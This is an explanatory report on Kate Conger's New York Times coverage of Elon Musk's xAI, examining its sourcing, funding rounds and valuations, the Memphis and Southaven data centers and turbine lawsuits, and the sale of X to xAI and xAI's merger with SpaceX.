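# Kate Conger's New York Times coverage of xAI's founding, funding and merger with X

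## Kate Conger's beat and the Times report on how xAI began

Kate Conger is a technology reporter for the New York Times who covers X, the social network formerly called Twitter, and its owner, Elon Musk. In 2023 Musk, who also runs Tesla and SpaceX, founded the artificial intelligence company xAI to compete with OpenAI, the ChatGPT maker he had helped start in 2015. xAI trained its chatbot partly on X users' posts and bought X in March 2025, so Conger came to cover xAI too.

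Conger began at SF Weekly and the San Francisco Examiner, covered technology policy and cybersecurity at TechCrunch, and then worked at Gizmodo, where she broke the story of Google engineer James Damore's memo on diversity. She joined the Times in July 2018. Penguin Random House's author page, *Kate Conger*, lists hackers, labor disputes in the gig economy and AI in autonomous weapons among the other subjects she has covered. NLGJA, an association of LGBTQ journalists, introduced her at its 2026 conference as a reporter who also writes about the political influence of billionaires. She and her Times colleague Ryan Mac wrote *Character Limit* (2024), a book about Musk's purchase of Twitter. Its subtitle, *How Elon Musk Destroyed Twitter*, is a published judgment of a man she also covers as a news reporter.

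The Times's coverage of xAI runs to at least six articles, and at least three of them carry Conger's byline:

- April 27, 2023: The New York Times' *Elon Musk Ramps Up A.I. Efforts, Even as He Warns of Dangers* (2023). Authors unconfirmed.
- December 24, 2024: *Elon Musk's xAI Raises $6 Billion in New Funding*, by Conger.
- March 2025: a report on xAI's purchase of X. Authors unconfirmed.
- September 2025, most likely: an account of a staff meeting with Musk, which Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Is Becoming a Leaky Ship* summarized. Authors unconfirmed.
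- January 2026: a report on a further round of funding, by Conger.
- February 2, 2026: *Elon Musk Merges SpaceX With His A.I. Start-Up xAI*, by Mac, Conger, Maureen Farrell and Rob Copeland.

The Las Vegas Sun reprinted the April 2023 article without a byline, as newspapers often do with syndicated copy, so Conger's part in it is unclear. Like Musk, the Times has a dispute with OpenAI, which it has been suing since December 2023 over the use of its journalism to train AI. The April 2023 article came out eight months before the suit, and the others came after it.

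A few terms recur throughout the coverage. xAI is the company Musk registered in March 2023 and announced that July. SpaceX bought it in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July. In October, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXSI to SpaceXSI* (2026), Musk promised to rename it again because President Trump wanted people to speak of "super intelligence". X is the social network Musk bought in October 2022 for $44 billion, and Grok is the chatbot xAI offers on it. In a funding round, a private company raises money by selling new shares or borrowing. A valuation is the price put on the whole company. A "pre-money" valuation excludes the new investment and a "post-money" valuation includes it, so a company worth $40 million pre-money that sells $10 million of new shares is worth $50 million post-money, and the new investors own a fifth of it. In an all-stock deal, the buyer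 pays in its own shares instead of cash, so the price is only as reliable as the value the two sides put on those shares.

### What the April 2023 article rests on

The article opens in December 2022, two months after Musk bought Twitter. OpenAI was paying Twitter about $2 million a year for a feed of every tweet, which it used in building ChatGPT. When Musk found out, he thought the price was too low and cut OpenAI off. The Times attributes all of this, including the figure, to "two people with knowledge of the matter", whom it does not name. Readers cannot tell whether the two worked for Twitter, OpenAI or neither, so they cannot judge what the sources stood to gain. An insider could know the exact price of the license, but the account of what Musk thought of it is less certain, because the sources could only report what they had seen or heard.

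Fox Business' *Elon Musk ramps up AI efforts as he warns of pitfalls* recounted a Twitter exchange about Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, in which Musk made a related complaint about the use of Twitter data and added "Lawsuit time". That makes the story of the cutoff more plausible, but it doesn't confirm the $2 million.

Three unnamed people told the Times that Musk was in talks with Jimmy Ba, a University of Toronto professor known for a popular algorithm for training AI systems, about building a company called X.AI. Neither Musk nor Ba answered requests for comment. Eleven weeks later, xAI listed Ba among its founding staff, so the sources were right on this point. That does not make the license fee story more reliable, because nothing shows that the same people supplied both stories.

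The Times also reported that Twitter had hired two researchers from Google's AI lab DeepMind. It again relied on two unnamed people, but it credited The Information and Insider with reporting the hires earlier. Reports from three newsrooms are stronger evidence than a report from one, though all three may have spoken to the same few people.

The company's registration is better documented. The Times cited Nevada documents that named Musk and his financial manager, Jared Birchall, as the officers of X.AI, and it credited The Wall Street Journal with finding them first. Reporters at the Associated Press also looked the company up on the website of Nevada's secretary of state, a check anyone can repeat. Associated Press' *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023) gives the date of formation as March 9, with Musk as director and Birchall as secretary. Such a filing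 shows that a company exists, when it was formed and who is responsible for it, but not its funding or plans. On those, Metz and McBride (2023), in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*, later recalled an April report in the Financial Times. Citing unidentified people, it said that Musk was sounding out investors in Tesla and SpaceX and had acquired thousands of processors from the chipmaker Nvidia.

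The remaining evidence is what Musk said publicly in tweets, at conferences and in a television interview. There is no doubt about what he said, but the people quoted at the end of the article disagree about whether he said it for the reasons he gave.

### Musk and AI before xAI

The Times traced Musk's involvement in AI to 2011, when he was an early investor in DeepMind, a London start-up that had set out the year before to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do anything the human brain can. In Time, Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson writes that Musk met Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, in 2012. Musk explained that a settlement on Mars might preserve human consciousness if war or an asteroid ended civilization on Earth, and Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of threats. Musk thought about it in silence for almost a minute, then put $5 million into DeepMind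 so that he could watch what it was doing. The one-year difference between the accounts matters less than the motive Isaacson gives, which is that Musk first invested in AI as a precaution. Google later bought DeepMind, then a company of 50 people, for $650 million.

In 2014, answering questions at an aerospace event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Musk said, "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon." In the stories, he said, the man with the pentagram and holy water feels sure he can control the demon, but it never works out. Pastis (2023) quotes this passage at greater length in *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’* The Times took the remark as a sign that Musk was then hesitant to build AI himself. That winter he spoke at a private conference in Puerto Rico run by the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned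 with risks to human survival, and gave the institute $10 million.

In the summer of 2015, Musk met researchers and entrepreneurs at a dinner at the Rosewood, a hotel in Menlo Park, California. By the end of the year he had founded OpenAI with several of the guests, including Sam Altman, then president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and the researcher Ilya Sutskever. They set it up as a nonprofit, with $1 billion in pledges from Musk and others, and promised to share its software code with the world. Musk and Altman argued that harmful AI would be less of a threat if everyone had the technology, not only Google and Facebook.

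As OpenAI moved toward the technology behind ChatGPT, many of its employees came to disagree with that argument. They concluded that open release was dangerous because people could use the software to produce and spread falsehoods faster, and they wanted to keep some ideas and code private. When Musk later complained that OpenAI had closed itself off, he was attacking a decision that many of its staff had defended for the sake of safety, which was also the reason he and Altman had given for promising openness.

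Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. Two unnamed people told the Times that he left partly because of a growing conflict of interest, since Tesla was building its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, and Musk had hired away a key OpenAI employee to work on it. OpenAI had said much the same in a blog post at the time, which the Associated Press quoted. In 2019 Musk agreed that the two companies had competed for people, and added, "I didn't agree with some of what OpenAI team wanted to do". The Wall Street Journal attributed his departure to a power struggle with Altman over control of the lab, an account Fortune (2023) repeated in April 2023. These accounts can all be true. They affect how much weight to give Musk's later criticism, because a founder who lost a fight for control has a personal grievance, apart from any principle. Altman declined to discuss Musk with the Times but said of OpenAI's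 splits in general, "There is disagreement, mistrust, egos."

OpenAI created a for-profit arm the year after Musk left, and Microsoft later invested about $13 billion. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Musk told Altman that it was "scary good". But on February 17, 2023, he tweeted that Microsoft now effectively controlled a lab he had meant as a counterweight to Google, adding, "Not what I intended at all." News of a project to rival ChatGPT had spread by the end of that month, as Prakash (2023) reported in *Elon Musk is working on a rival to the ‘woke’ A.I. company*.

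The order of events in March is awkward for Musk. He registered X.AI on March 9. About two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, which Musk signed, asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and former OpenAI board member, later told Bloomberg that he looked "a little bit askance" at anyone who signs a pause while speeding up his own effort. Hoffman was not neutral, because he had co-founded a competing AI company, Inflection, but his point holds because the filing date is public record. Musk's best defense is that a pause would have bound his company too, and that nobody paused.

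In mid-April, Musk told the former Fox News host Tucker Carlson in an interview that he wanted to build "TruthGPT", which he described as a "maximum-truth-seeking" AI.

### Musk's stated reasons, and two readings of them

Musk's most frequent complaint was about money. OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit and now earned profits for investors, and he told Carlson that nobody wanted "a profit-maximizing demon from hell". OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, told the Times that a nonprofit still governed the lab and that investors' profits were capped. Her reply fairly answers the charge that OpenAI had become an ordinary company, but it doesn't address Musk's worry about Microsoft. He put that worry more carefully in a May interview with CNBC, where, Pastis reported, he said Microsoft might have more control than OpenAI's own leaders realized. In the same interview, Musk called himself "a huge idiot"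 for leaving OpenAI before it took off, which sounds more like regret at a missed chance than an objection to how OpenAI was structured.

Musk also objected that OpenAI was building technology that took sides in political and social debates, and he told Carlson that ChatGPT "is being trained to be politically correct". He had spoken publicly of a rival that would produce politically charged material without restrictions. He also saw this as a safety problem, because he thought an AI taught to shade the truth was dangerous. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, told ABC News that unreliable AI does pose a safety risk, but that tying the problem to political correctness might be a mistake: "You have to separate the truth from the politics". Marcus's distinction is useful because a chatbot can be free of liberal bias and still get its facts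 wrong.

Musk had helped found OpenAI as a check on the largest technology companies, and he told Carlson that it no longer served as one. In the May interview he described a falling-out with Larry Page, a founder of Google, whom he found "cavalier" about AI. Musk's proposed remedy in 2015 was to spread the technology as widely as possible. It is harder to see how his 2023 remedy, starting another company and running it himself, disperses power.

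The last reason is that Musk's own AI would be safer. According to the Times, unnamed people who had discussed the subject with him said that he had long seen his efforts as better and safer than his competitors'. Musk made a version of this case on air when he told Carlson that an AI that wants to understand humanity is less likely to destroy it. The step from curiosity to restraint is a large one, since people study many things that they also destroy, and he offered little to support it.

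By July, Musk was also arguing that AGI seemed likely to arrive whatever he did, so he could either watch or take part, as Fortune (2023) reported after the launch. This partly explains how he could both sign the pause letter and found a lab, but any developer, including OpenAI, could make the same argument.

The Times reporters ended their article by considering whether Musk meant what he said. Experts who had talked with him about AI believed his fears were sincere, even as he built the technology himself. Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, said Musk thought AI would be a major turning point and that "if it is poorly managed, it is ...". Aguirre was also a founder of the Future of Life Institute, which had received $10 million from Musk and had just published the letter Musk signed.

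Others thought that Musk's wish to promote his companies and profit from them had shaped his position. The article's named critic is Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington who had attended AI events alongside Musk. Calo contrasted the talk of killer robots with Tesla's record: "A car that his company made has already killed somebody." The month before, US regulators had opened an investigation into a fatal crash in which a Tesla, possibly under automated control, hit a parked firetruck. Calo's remark is evidence that Musk tolerated risk in his own products while warning of it elsewhere, but it is not direct evidence of what he wanted from an AI company. Musk could both fear AI and expect to make money from it, and the Times did not pursue the question further.

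### The launch in July 2023

Musk announced xAI on July 12, 2023, with a website that named 12 men, himself included. He had complained that a few big companies dominated AI, and he hired largely from those companies. By Metz and McBride's count, most of the men had worked at Google or at DeepMind, which Google owned. Among them were Igor Babuschkin, Toby Pohlen, Tony Wu and Christian Szegedy, who had spent years as a research scientist at Google. The team's other former employers included Microsoft and Tesla. Ba and another academic, Guodong Zhang, came from Toronto. Ba was one of the best-known hires. He and Diederik Kingma had written the 2014 paper on "Adam", a method for adjusting a neural network's internal settings during training, and researchers had cited it more than 95,000 times.

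The company's stated mission was to "understand the true nature of the universe", close to the wording Musk had used for TruthGPT in April. Three days later, McBride and Metz (2023) reported Musk's own explanation of the goal in *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*, a headline that gives an idea of how broad the goal was. The mission committed xAI to very little, because no one could say what would count as failing at it, and it left out the earlier complaints about profit and political bias.

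The website named Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser. That spring his group had published a warning about AI, signed by the chief executives of OpenAI and DeepMind, among others. Pastis read the appointment as a hint of Musk's old concerns, and noted that the site otherwise did little more than list people and a goal. The listing shows that Musk wanted the connection, but not whether Hendrycks could stop or change anything.

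The site also said xAI was separate from X Corp., Twitter's parent company, but would "work closely" with Twitter, Tesla and other companies. xAI and X Corp. remained separate until March 2025.

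## Funding rounds and data centers in company statements and investor data

On January 6, 2026, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, and Conger reported the announcement for the Times. The copy syndicated in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *Elon Musk's xAI raises $20 billion* (2026), omits her byline, but the blog Pixel Envy quotes the article under her name. The article's figures come from xAI, two unnamed people and PitchBook, a firm that tracks private investment.

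xAI supplied the $20 billion, the original target of $15 billion and the investors' names. In its statement, xAI (2026) listed Valor Equity Partners, Fidelity and the Qatar Investment Authority among others, with Nvidia as a "strategic" investor. Conger added that Antonio Gracias, who leads Valor, is Musk's friend and a former Tesla board member. xAI did not disclose what each investor paid or how much of the total was debt, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026) pointed out. Nvidia had planned to put in up to $2 billion, and because xAI buys Nvidia's chips, some of that money would return to Nvidia as sales.

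The two unnamed people said the investment could push xAI's valuation above the $230 billion it was already on track to reach with the planned $15 billion. If the $230 billion included that $15 billion, selling another $5 billion of shares at the same price would bring the valuation to $235 billion. The article does not identify the two people's employers or say whether they owned shares.

PitchBook counted more than $42 billion raised since xAI's founding. SpaceX's later *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus for its stock market listing, gives the number and price of the preferred shares xAI sold in each round. Multiplying these gives a total of about $40.4 billion, counting the full $20 billion. Adding the $5 billion xAI borrowed in June 2025 brings it to about $45.4 billion. PitchBook's count falls between the two totals, so it is about right,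 though Conger doesn't say in her article whether it includes loans.

The prospectus also suggests that the January round was all equity. xAI had authorized 265 million shares for it at $75.46 each, or almost exactly $20 billion, and had sold $13.5 billion of them by the end of December. xAI's statement claimed about 600 million monthly users across X and Grok, a figure Conger left out. In the prospectus, SpaceX put the number at about 520 million for the end of 2025, including 89 million who used Grok's AI features.

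### The earlier rounds

The sources for the earlier rounds are just as mixed. Wagner's *Elon Musk seeks to raise $1 billion for xAI* (2023) used a Securities and Exchange Commission filing. Fortune's *Elon Musk’s xAI raises $6 billion from Sequoia, Andreessen, and Saudi royals* (2024), an Associated Press report, combined a company statement with a valuation Musk had posted on X. Conger covered the next round in the New York Times' *Elon Musk’s xAI Raises $6 Billion in New Funding*. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s XAI Raises $10 Billion at $200 Billion Valuation* (2025) relied on unnamed people. The share prices below all come from SpaceX's prospectus.

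| Date | Amount | Valuation | Share price | Source for amount and valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | $1 billion sought, nearly $135 million raised | Not given | $1.00 | Wagner |
| May 2024 | $6 billion | $18 billion pre-money | $11.97 | Fortune |
| December 2024 | $6 billion | $35 billion to $40 billion | $21.65 | New York Times |
| June 2025 | $5 billion of debt | Not applicable | Not applicable | SpaceX |
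| 2025 | $6.4 billion of shares | Not given | $36.56 | SpaceX |
| September 2025 | Over $10 billion | $200 billion | No separate price | Bloomberg Government |
| January 2026 | $20 billion | Above $230 billion | $75.46 | Hawaii Tribune-Herald |

Musk wrote that xAI was worth $18 billion before the May 2024 investment. Adding the $6 billion gives a post-money valuation of $24 billion, the figure the Times used afterwards, and a 25 percent stake for the new investors. But the prospectus records $7.0 billion of shares at the May price, which gives a valuation of $25 billion and a 28 percent stake.

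The Times wrote that the new money in December 2024 "could value" xAI at $35 billion to $40 billion, citing its own earlier reporting. The share prices suggest a higher figure. At $11.97 a share, an $18 billion company has about 1.5 billion shares, and the May investors' 585 million bring the total to about 2.1 billion. At December's price of $21.65, those shares were worth about $45 billion, before counting the new $6 billion. This assumes that Musk's $18 billion covered every share. Even so, the Times's range was probably out of date by the time the deal closed, because a $40 billion valuation would mean xAI had fewer shares after the December round than before it.

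Bloomberg reported in September 2025, citing an unnamed person, that xAI had raised over $10 billion, but SpaceX lists no shares sold at a price between $36.56 and $75.46. The money was probably an early part of the round that xAI announced the following January, so adding the two figures would count it twice.

Musk's other companies also held shares in xAI. SpaceX held about $2 billion of the $6.4 billion of shares that xAI issued at $36.56 each, so Musk ran both the buyer and the seller for nearly a third of that round. X held a quarter of the first series, which fits Musk's November 2023 statement, reported by Wagner, that X's investors would own 25 percent of xAI.

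Lenders were more cautious than share buyers. In June 2025 xAI issued $3 billion of notes at 12.5 percent interest and took out $2 billion in loans, half at the same fixed rate. X had borrowed at 9.5 percent that February. In November xAI sold some of its computing equipment and leased it back. SpaceX records that transaction in its accounts as about $4.5 billion of debt.

xAI's valuation rose about ninefold, from $24 billion in 2024 to more than $230 billion in 2026, but the later figure includes X, which xAI had bought in between, with its advertising business and debts. It also includes the cash investors had put in since 2024. The share price is a better measure of an early investor's gain, because xAI's existing shares carried over one for one in the purchase of X. It rose just over sixfold, from $11.97 to $75.46. This increase doesn't measure the AI business alone either, since each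 share now also carried a claim on X.

### What the money built

xAI spent heavily on Colossus, its group of data centers in and around Memphis. The first, announced in June 2024, occupies a former Electrolux factory in South Memphis. According to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, Musk has said that xAI looked for an empty factory after hearing that a new building could take up to two years.

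SpaceX says in its prospectus that xAI brought the first cluster of computers at Colossus online in 122 days, and the first at Colossus II in 91. It compares these times with about two years for a 100-megawatt data center on an undeveloped site. Although 122 days is very fast, the comparison overstates xAI's advantage, because the Colossus building already had walls and a roof and the count stops at the first cluster.

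Colossus 1 uses more than 220,000 Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips developers use to train AI models. Scientific American reports an estimate of more than twice that number for Colossus 2. In its January statement, xAI claimed "over one million H100 GPU equivalents". That figure counts each newer, faster chip as the number of H100s, an older Nvidia model, that would do the same work, so both sets of figures could be right.

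The two sites together provide about one gigawatt of computing power. The local grid could not deliver enough electricity on xAI's schedule, so the company brought in portable gas turbines. In early 2025 it applied for a permit for 15 permanent turbines at Colossus 1. Four months later the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, flew over the site and found 35 in place. The county health department approved the permit for 15 after the group threatened to sue.

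Colossus 2 is also in Memphis, just north of the Mississippi border, and its power plant is across the border in Southaven. Mississippi's environmental regulator let xAI run portable turbines there for up to 12 months without air permits. xAI said it had 27 in January 2026. The regulator counted 46 in May, 60 in June and 69 in July. Those 69 have a total capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, enough for more than 1.4 million homes. More than 300 people attended a hearing on a permit for 41 permanent turbines at the site. Every speaker opposed the permit, and the state has since approved it.

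### The NAACP lawsuit

The NAACP sued in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which requires permits for large stationary sources of pollution. It argues that dozens of portable turbines running side by side are in effect one power plant. The company says that the machines are mobile and that the state had allowed them. William Jerome, a Southaven alderman, defended the company to Scientific American, saying, "So are they unpermitted? Yeah, but they're not illegal." The state's permission does not settle the matter because the act is federal, and in January the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that temporary turbines above its emissions thresholds may still need permits.

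The plaintiffs' lawyers say the plant can emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, a main ingredient of smog, and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year. These figures, from Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), are for potential emissions, not measured ones. One resident, Taylor Logsdon, put air monitors around her house. A preliminary analysis of four months of readings found fine-particle levels above the EPA's daily standard about a third of the time, but the monitors could not show how much came from the turbines. Residents have also filed a class action over the noise.

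In June the Justice Department asked to join the case on the company's side and have it dismissed. Bode and Masnick's *Xai stories* quotes the department's claim that the suit "threatens American national, economic, and energy security". A Pentagon official swore that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. The Pentagon is a customer of the company, with a contract worth up to $200 million. The official's testimony is relevant to how much harm a shutdown would do, but not to whether the turbines needed permits.

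On October 19 the federal district court let the department join the case but refused to dismiss it, because it found nothing in the act that lets the government end a citizens' suit on its own. In a ruling released on October 30, Judge Debra Brown rejected the company's own motion to dismiss. She upheld the NAACP's right to sue, according to Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX's Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that she also held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan. That removes an important part of the company's defense, but the judge has not yet decided whether the company broke the law.

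On July 30 Mississippi agreed to let 13 of the turbines, which were about to reach the 12-month limit, run until the end of the year. The company must retire the rest as it brings permanent ones into service, and the newest could stay until July 2027.

Mississippi Governor Tate Reeves calls xAI's Southaven expansion, at more than $20 billion, the largest private investment in the state's history. Southaven's mayor predicted that it would bring more than 100 jobs and about $60 million in new public revenue. The mayor of Memphis says xAI did not ask for the property tax breaks that companies there usually negotiate. xAI also promised Memphis a plant to recycle wastewater for cooling, but it stopped construction partway through, and the city had no binding agreement requiring the company to finish.

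Conger's January 2026 article covers Memphis in one sentence, which says that Musk "spent aggressively on building data centers" there to catch up with his rivals. The NAACP had not yet sued, but the fight over the turbines at Colossus 1 was well under way by mid-2025. None of the six Times articles on xAI listed earlier is mainly about the data centers, though other Times reporters may have covered them. The closest reporting came from Neil Strebig of The Commercial Appeal, a Memphis newspaper. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Local Reporter Neil Strebig on Covering xAI's Expansion in Memphis and Beyond*, he said that for a long time xAI had no press officer or even an email address for reporters, so he relied on public records requests and residents. In June he found a count of 57 portable turbines, which company announcements had not given, in emails between state staff and an engineering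 firm.

### Renting the data centers to rivals

In May 2026 SpaceX disclosed that it was renting part of Colossus to Anthropic, whose chatbot Claude competes directly with Grok. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower fees in the first two months, according to the prospectus passage quoted in Willison (2026). Scientific American reports that the deal covers about 325,000 GPUs across Colossus 1 and 2 and could bring in more than $40 billion. But either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, so at any time SpaceX is assured of only about three months of payments, or $3.75 billion.

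In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX's AI segment, which includes X, had revenue of $818 million and an operating loss of $2.47 billion. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* presented Anthropic's rental payments as a way to offset part of that loss. Three months of payments at that rate would exceed the loss, before subtracting the cost of running the machines.

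Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* carried PitchBook's analysis of a figure that SpaceX had removed from an earlier draft, a building cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two clusters at Colossus II. PitchBook used the figure to calculate that Anthropic's rent would repay the investment in under a month. That estimate is much too optimistic, because the deleted figure must leave out most of the chips. At that price a full gigawatt would cost $2.7 billion, yet the AI segment's capital spending from January 2025 to March 2026 came to $20.4 billion. Anthropic would need to pay rent for more than 16 months to cover that spending, though some of it went on capacity Anthropic doesn't use.

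In January, xAI said the new funding would speed up its data centers, products and research toward "Understanding the Universe". It did not promise to reserve its computers for Grok, and renting them out could help pay for all three. SpaceX says it can train Grok at Colossus II while selling "select compute capacity" to others. But it rents Anthropic more capacity than all of Colossus 1 has, and it is hard to see how xAI keeps the "decisive compute advantage" it described to investors if a competitor can use so much of its computing power. The deal also complicates the Justice Department's argument, because some of the electricity from Southaven now runs a competitor's models as well as Grok.

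By November SpaceX was also renting capacity to Google, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). Musk reportedly renamed the chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete". The name contrasts with SpaceX's statement to investors in June that Grok was "one of the world's most advanced frontier models", though he may have meant it as a joke or to goad his engineers.

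## The sale of X to xAI and the merger with SpaceX

On March 28, 2025, Musk announced in a post on X that he had sold the social network to xAI in an all-stock deal. He valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. The New York Times' *Elon Musk Says He Has Sold X to His A.I. Start-Up xAI* took both figures from the post, and outsiders could not check them. Both companies were private and did not have to disclose their finances, as Ortutay pointed out in *Elon Musk sells X to his own xAI for $33 billion* (2025). X declined to comment to the Times.

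The Times rewrote the article after publishing it. An early version valued X at $30 billion, and the reporters warned in the opening sentence that the arrangement "may raise conflict-of-interest questions". The later version gives the correct figure of $33 billion and opens by describing the deal as showing "the financial maneuvering" inside Musk's business empire. It no longer includes the words "conflict of interest", but the reporters added a comparison with 2016, when Musk used Tesla's stock to buy SolarCity, a solar company run by his cousin. Musk was SolarCity's largest shareholder. The syndicated copy, The New York Times' *Elon Musk says he has sold X to his AI startup xAI* (2025), includes neither the warning nor the comparison.

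### What the prices meant

Musk reached the $33 billion figure by subtracting $12 billion of debt from $45 billion. The Times left out that calculation, which Bensinger reported in *Musk's social media firm X bought by his AI company*. Outsiders can now check only the debt figure. In SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), a later draft of its prospectus, X's notes and loans total about $12.6 billion at the end of 2024, so Musk's figure was slightly low.

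Adding the $33 billion to xAI's $80 billion gives a combined company worth $113 billion. X's shareholders received about 29 percent of it, and xAI's shareholders kept the other 71 percent.

Including debt, X's price rose from the $44 billion Musk paid in 2022 to $45 billion in the sale to xAI. The Times wrote that the price was down, but it compared the $44 billion with a sale price of $33 billion that excludes debt, which suggests a loss of a quarter. Banks lent about $13 billion toward the 2022 purchase, so Musk and his co-investors put in roughly $31 billion, and $33 billion was a small gain on that. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Bensinger that the extra $1 billion in the price including debt was no coincidence. If he was right, Musk chose a price that let X's investors break even.

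X also owned a stake in xAI, which Silverman (2025), in *Elon Musk's AI Grift*, puts at 10 percent. At Musk's $80 billion valuation of xAI, that stake was worth $8 billion. If X's $33 billion price included the stake, the social network itself accounted for only $25 billion, and the combined value of $113 billion counted the $8 billion twice.

The $80 billion valuation of xAI was double the roughly $40 billion the Times gave for December 2024. The actual rise was probably smaller, because December's share price implied a valuation of about $51 billion after the new investment. Bensinger also cited a media report of a recent round at $75 billion, although SpaceX's list of xAI's share sales includes no such round in early 2025. The next shares xAI sold, later in 2025, cost $36.56 each, 69 percent more than in December. That price is consistent with a valuation of $80 billion or slightly more,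 but it is weak confirmation, because SpaceX bought nearly a third of those shares.

In an all-stock deal, the ownership split depends only on the ratio of the two companies' prices, so Musk could have doubled both without changing it. The table compares the split at his prices with the split at the older prices the Times cited.

| Price of xAI | Price of X | Share for X's holders |
|---|---|---|
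| $80 billion | $33 billion | 29% |
| $80 billion | $12 billion | 13% |
| $40 billion | $33 billion | 45% |
| $40 billion | $12 billion | 23% |

Some of X's own investors had recently valued the company at $12 billion. Musk nearly tripled that figure for the sale, at the expense of xAI's shareholders, but he also doubled xAI's valuation, which offset much of the effect. At the older valuations, X's shareholders would have received 23 percent of the combined company instead of 29 percent. The six-point difference was worth about $7 billion at Musk's prices.

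### Two accounts of the deal

Musk wrote that the futures of the two companies were "intertwined" and that the deal would "combine the data, models, compute, distribution and talent". His explanation had some basis, because Grok drew on X for training data and users, and some engineers worked for both companies. But the companies were already doing all of this without a merger, which weakens the explanation. A single owner can still make such sharing simpler, since xAI no longer has to pay X for data or divide the income from Grok with a separate group of shareholders.

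The New York Times explained the sale in financial terms, reporting that Musk had put X, whose value had fallen, into xAI, whose value was rising. The valuations it quoted support this. It also reported that X's bankers had told investors in February, before the sale, that some of X's revenue came from xAI, the eventual buyer. Silverman, a critic of Musk writing in The Nation, went further and argued that xAI "conveniently bailed out Musk's unhappy X investors".

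The two explanations are compatible, since the merger could both help Grok and rescue X's investors. Musk's reasons explain why he would want to combine the companies, but not the price, which determined how much each group of shareholders got.

### The same owner on both sides

Musk held a majority of the votes in both companies, as SpaceX later disclosed, so nobody had to bargain over the price. In an ordinary sale, bargaining between buyer and seller gives outsiders some reason to trust the price. An anonymous xAI investor told Bensinger that Musk had not asked investors for approval.

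Accountants treat a merger between companies controlled by the same owner as an internal reorganization. SpaceX therefore kept X's assets at their old book values instead of recording them at the deal price, so its auditors did not have to judge whether X was worth $33 billion.

The deal most clearly benefited X's shareholders, who exchanged shares in a weakened advertising business for shares in an AI company that investors were eager to fund. The Saudi investor Prince Alwaleed bin Talal said he had requested the deal, which he expected to bring his companies' investments in X and xAI to between $4 billion and $5 billion.

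X's lenders gained as well. The banks behind the 2022 purchase had sold their loans the month before, and Espen Robak of Pluris Valuation Advisors told Bensinger that the debt was now worth more "for sure". The terms were generous, with one loan of about $6 billion paying 9.5 percent interest and carrying a 7.13 percent premium if X repaid the principal before October 27, 2026. SpaceX refinanced debt in March 2026, and if it paid off that loan then, the premium came to about $425 million.

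The xAI shareholders who owned nothing in X bore most of the risk. They gave up 29 percent of their company and took on a business with heavy interest costs. At the rates SpaceX gives for the end of 2025, X's two main loans cost about $1.4 billion a year in interest, more than half of X and xAI's combined 2024 revenue.

Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, wrote that "the future could not be brighter", but her job gave her reason to praise the deal. A better defense is that many investors held shares in both companies. Alwaleed described his companies as the second-largest investor in each, and a shareholder with equal percentages of both loses nothing from an uneven split. By January 2026 investors were paying $75.46 for an xAI share, more than twice the 2025 price, so buying X didn't ruin xAI's shareholders, though they might have made more without it.

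### SpaceX buys xAI

Ten months later, Musk again combined two of his companies. SpaceX and xAI signed their merger agreement on Saturday, January 31, 2026, and closed the deal on Monday. Under SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. Employees and others who worked for xAI could instead take $75.46 in cash for each unrestricted share, the price in the January round.

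Dividing $75.46 by 0.1433 gives a price of about $526.59 for a SpaceX share. Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, cites Bloomberg for the same figure but gives it as the price of an xAI share, which must be a mix-up. At the combined company's reported valuation of $1.25 trillion, xAI's holders received roughly a fifth of the company.

The conflict of interest is plainer in this agreement than in anything made public about the X deal. xAI's "sole director" determined that the terms were fair to its stockholders. SpaceX later disclosed that Musk had been a director of xAI before the merger, so he made that finding. SpaceX's directors approved the deal unanimously. They include Antonio Gracias, whose firm, Valor, had invested in xAI and leases computing equipment to it. Three of those leases call for about $20.2 billion in total payments,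 which SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries now guarantees.

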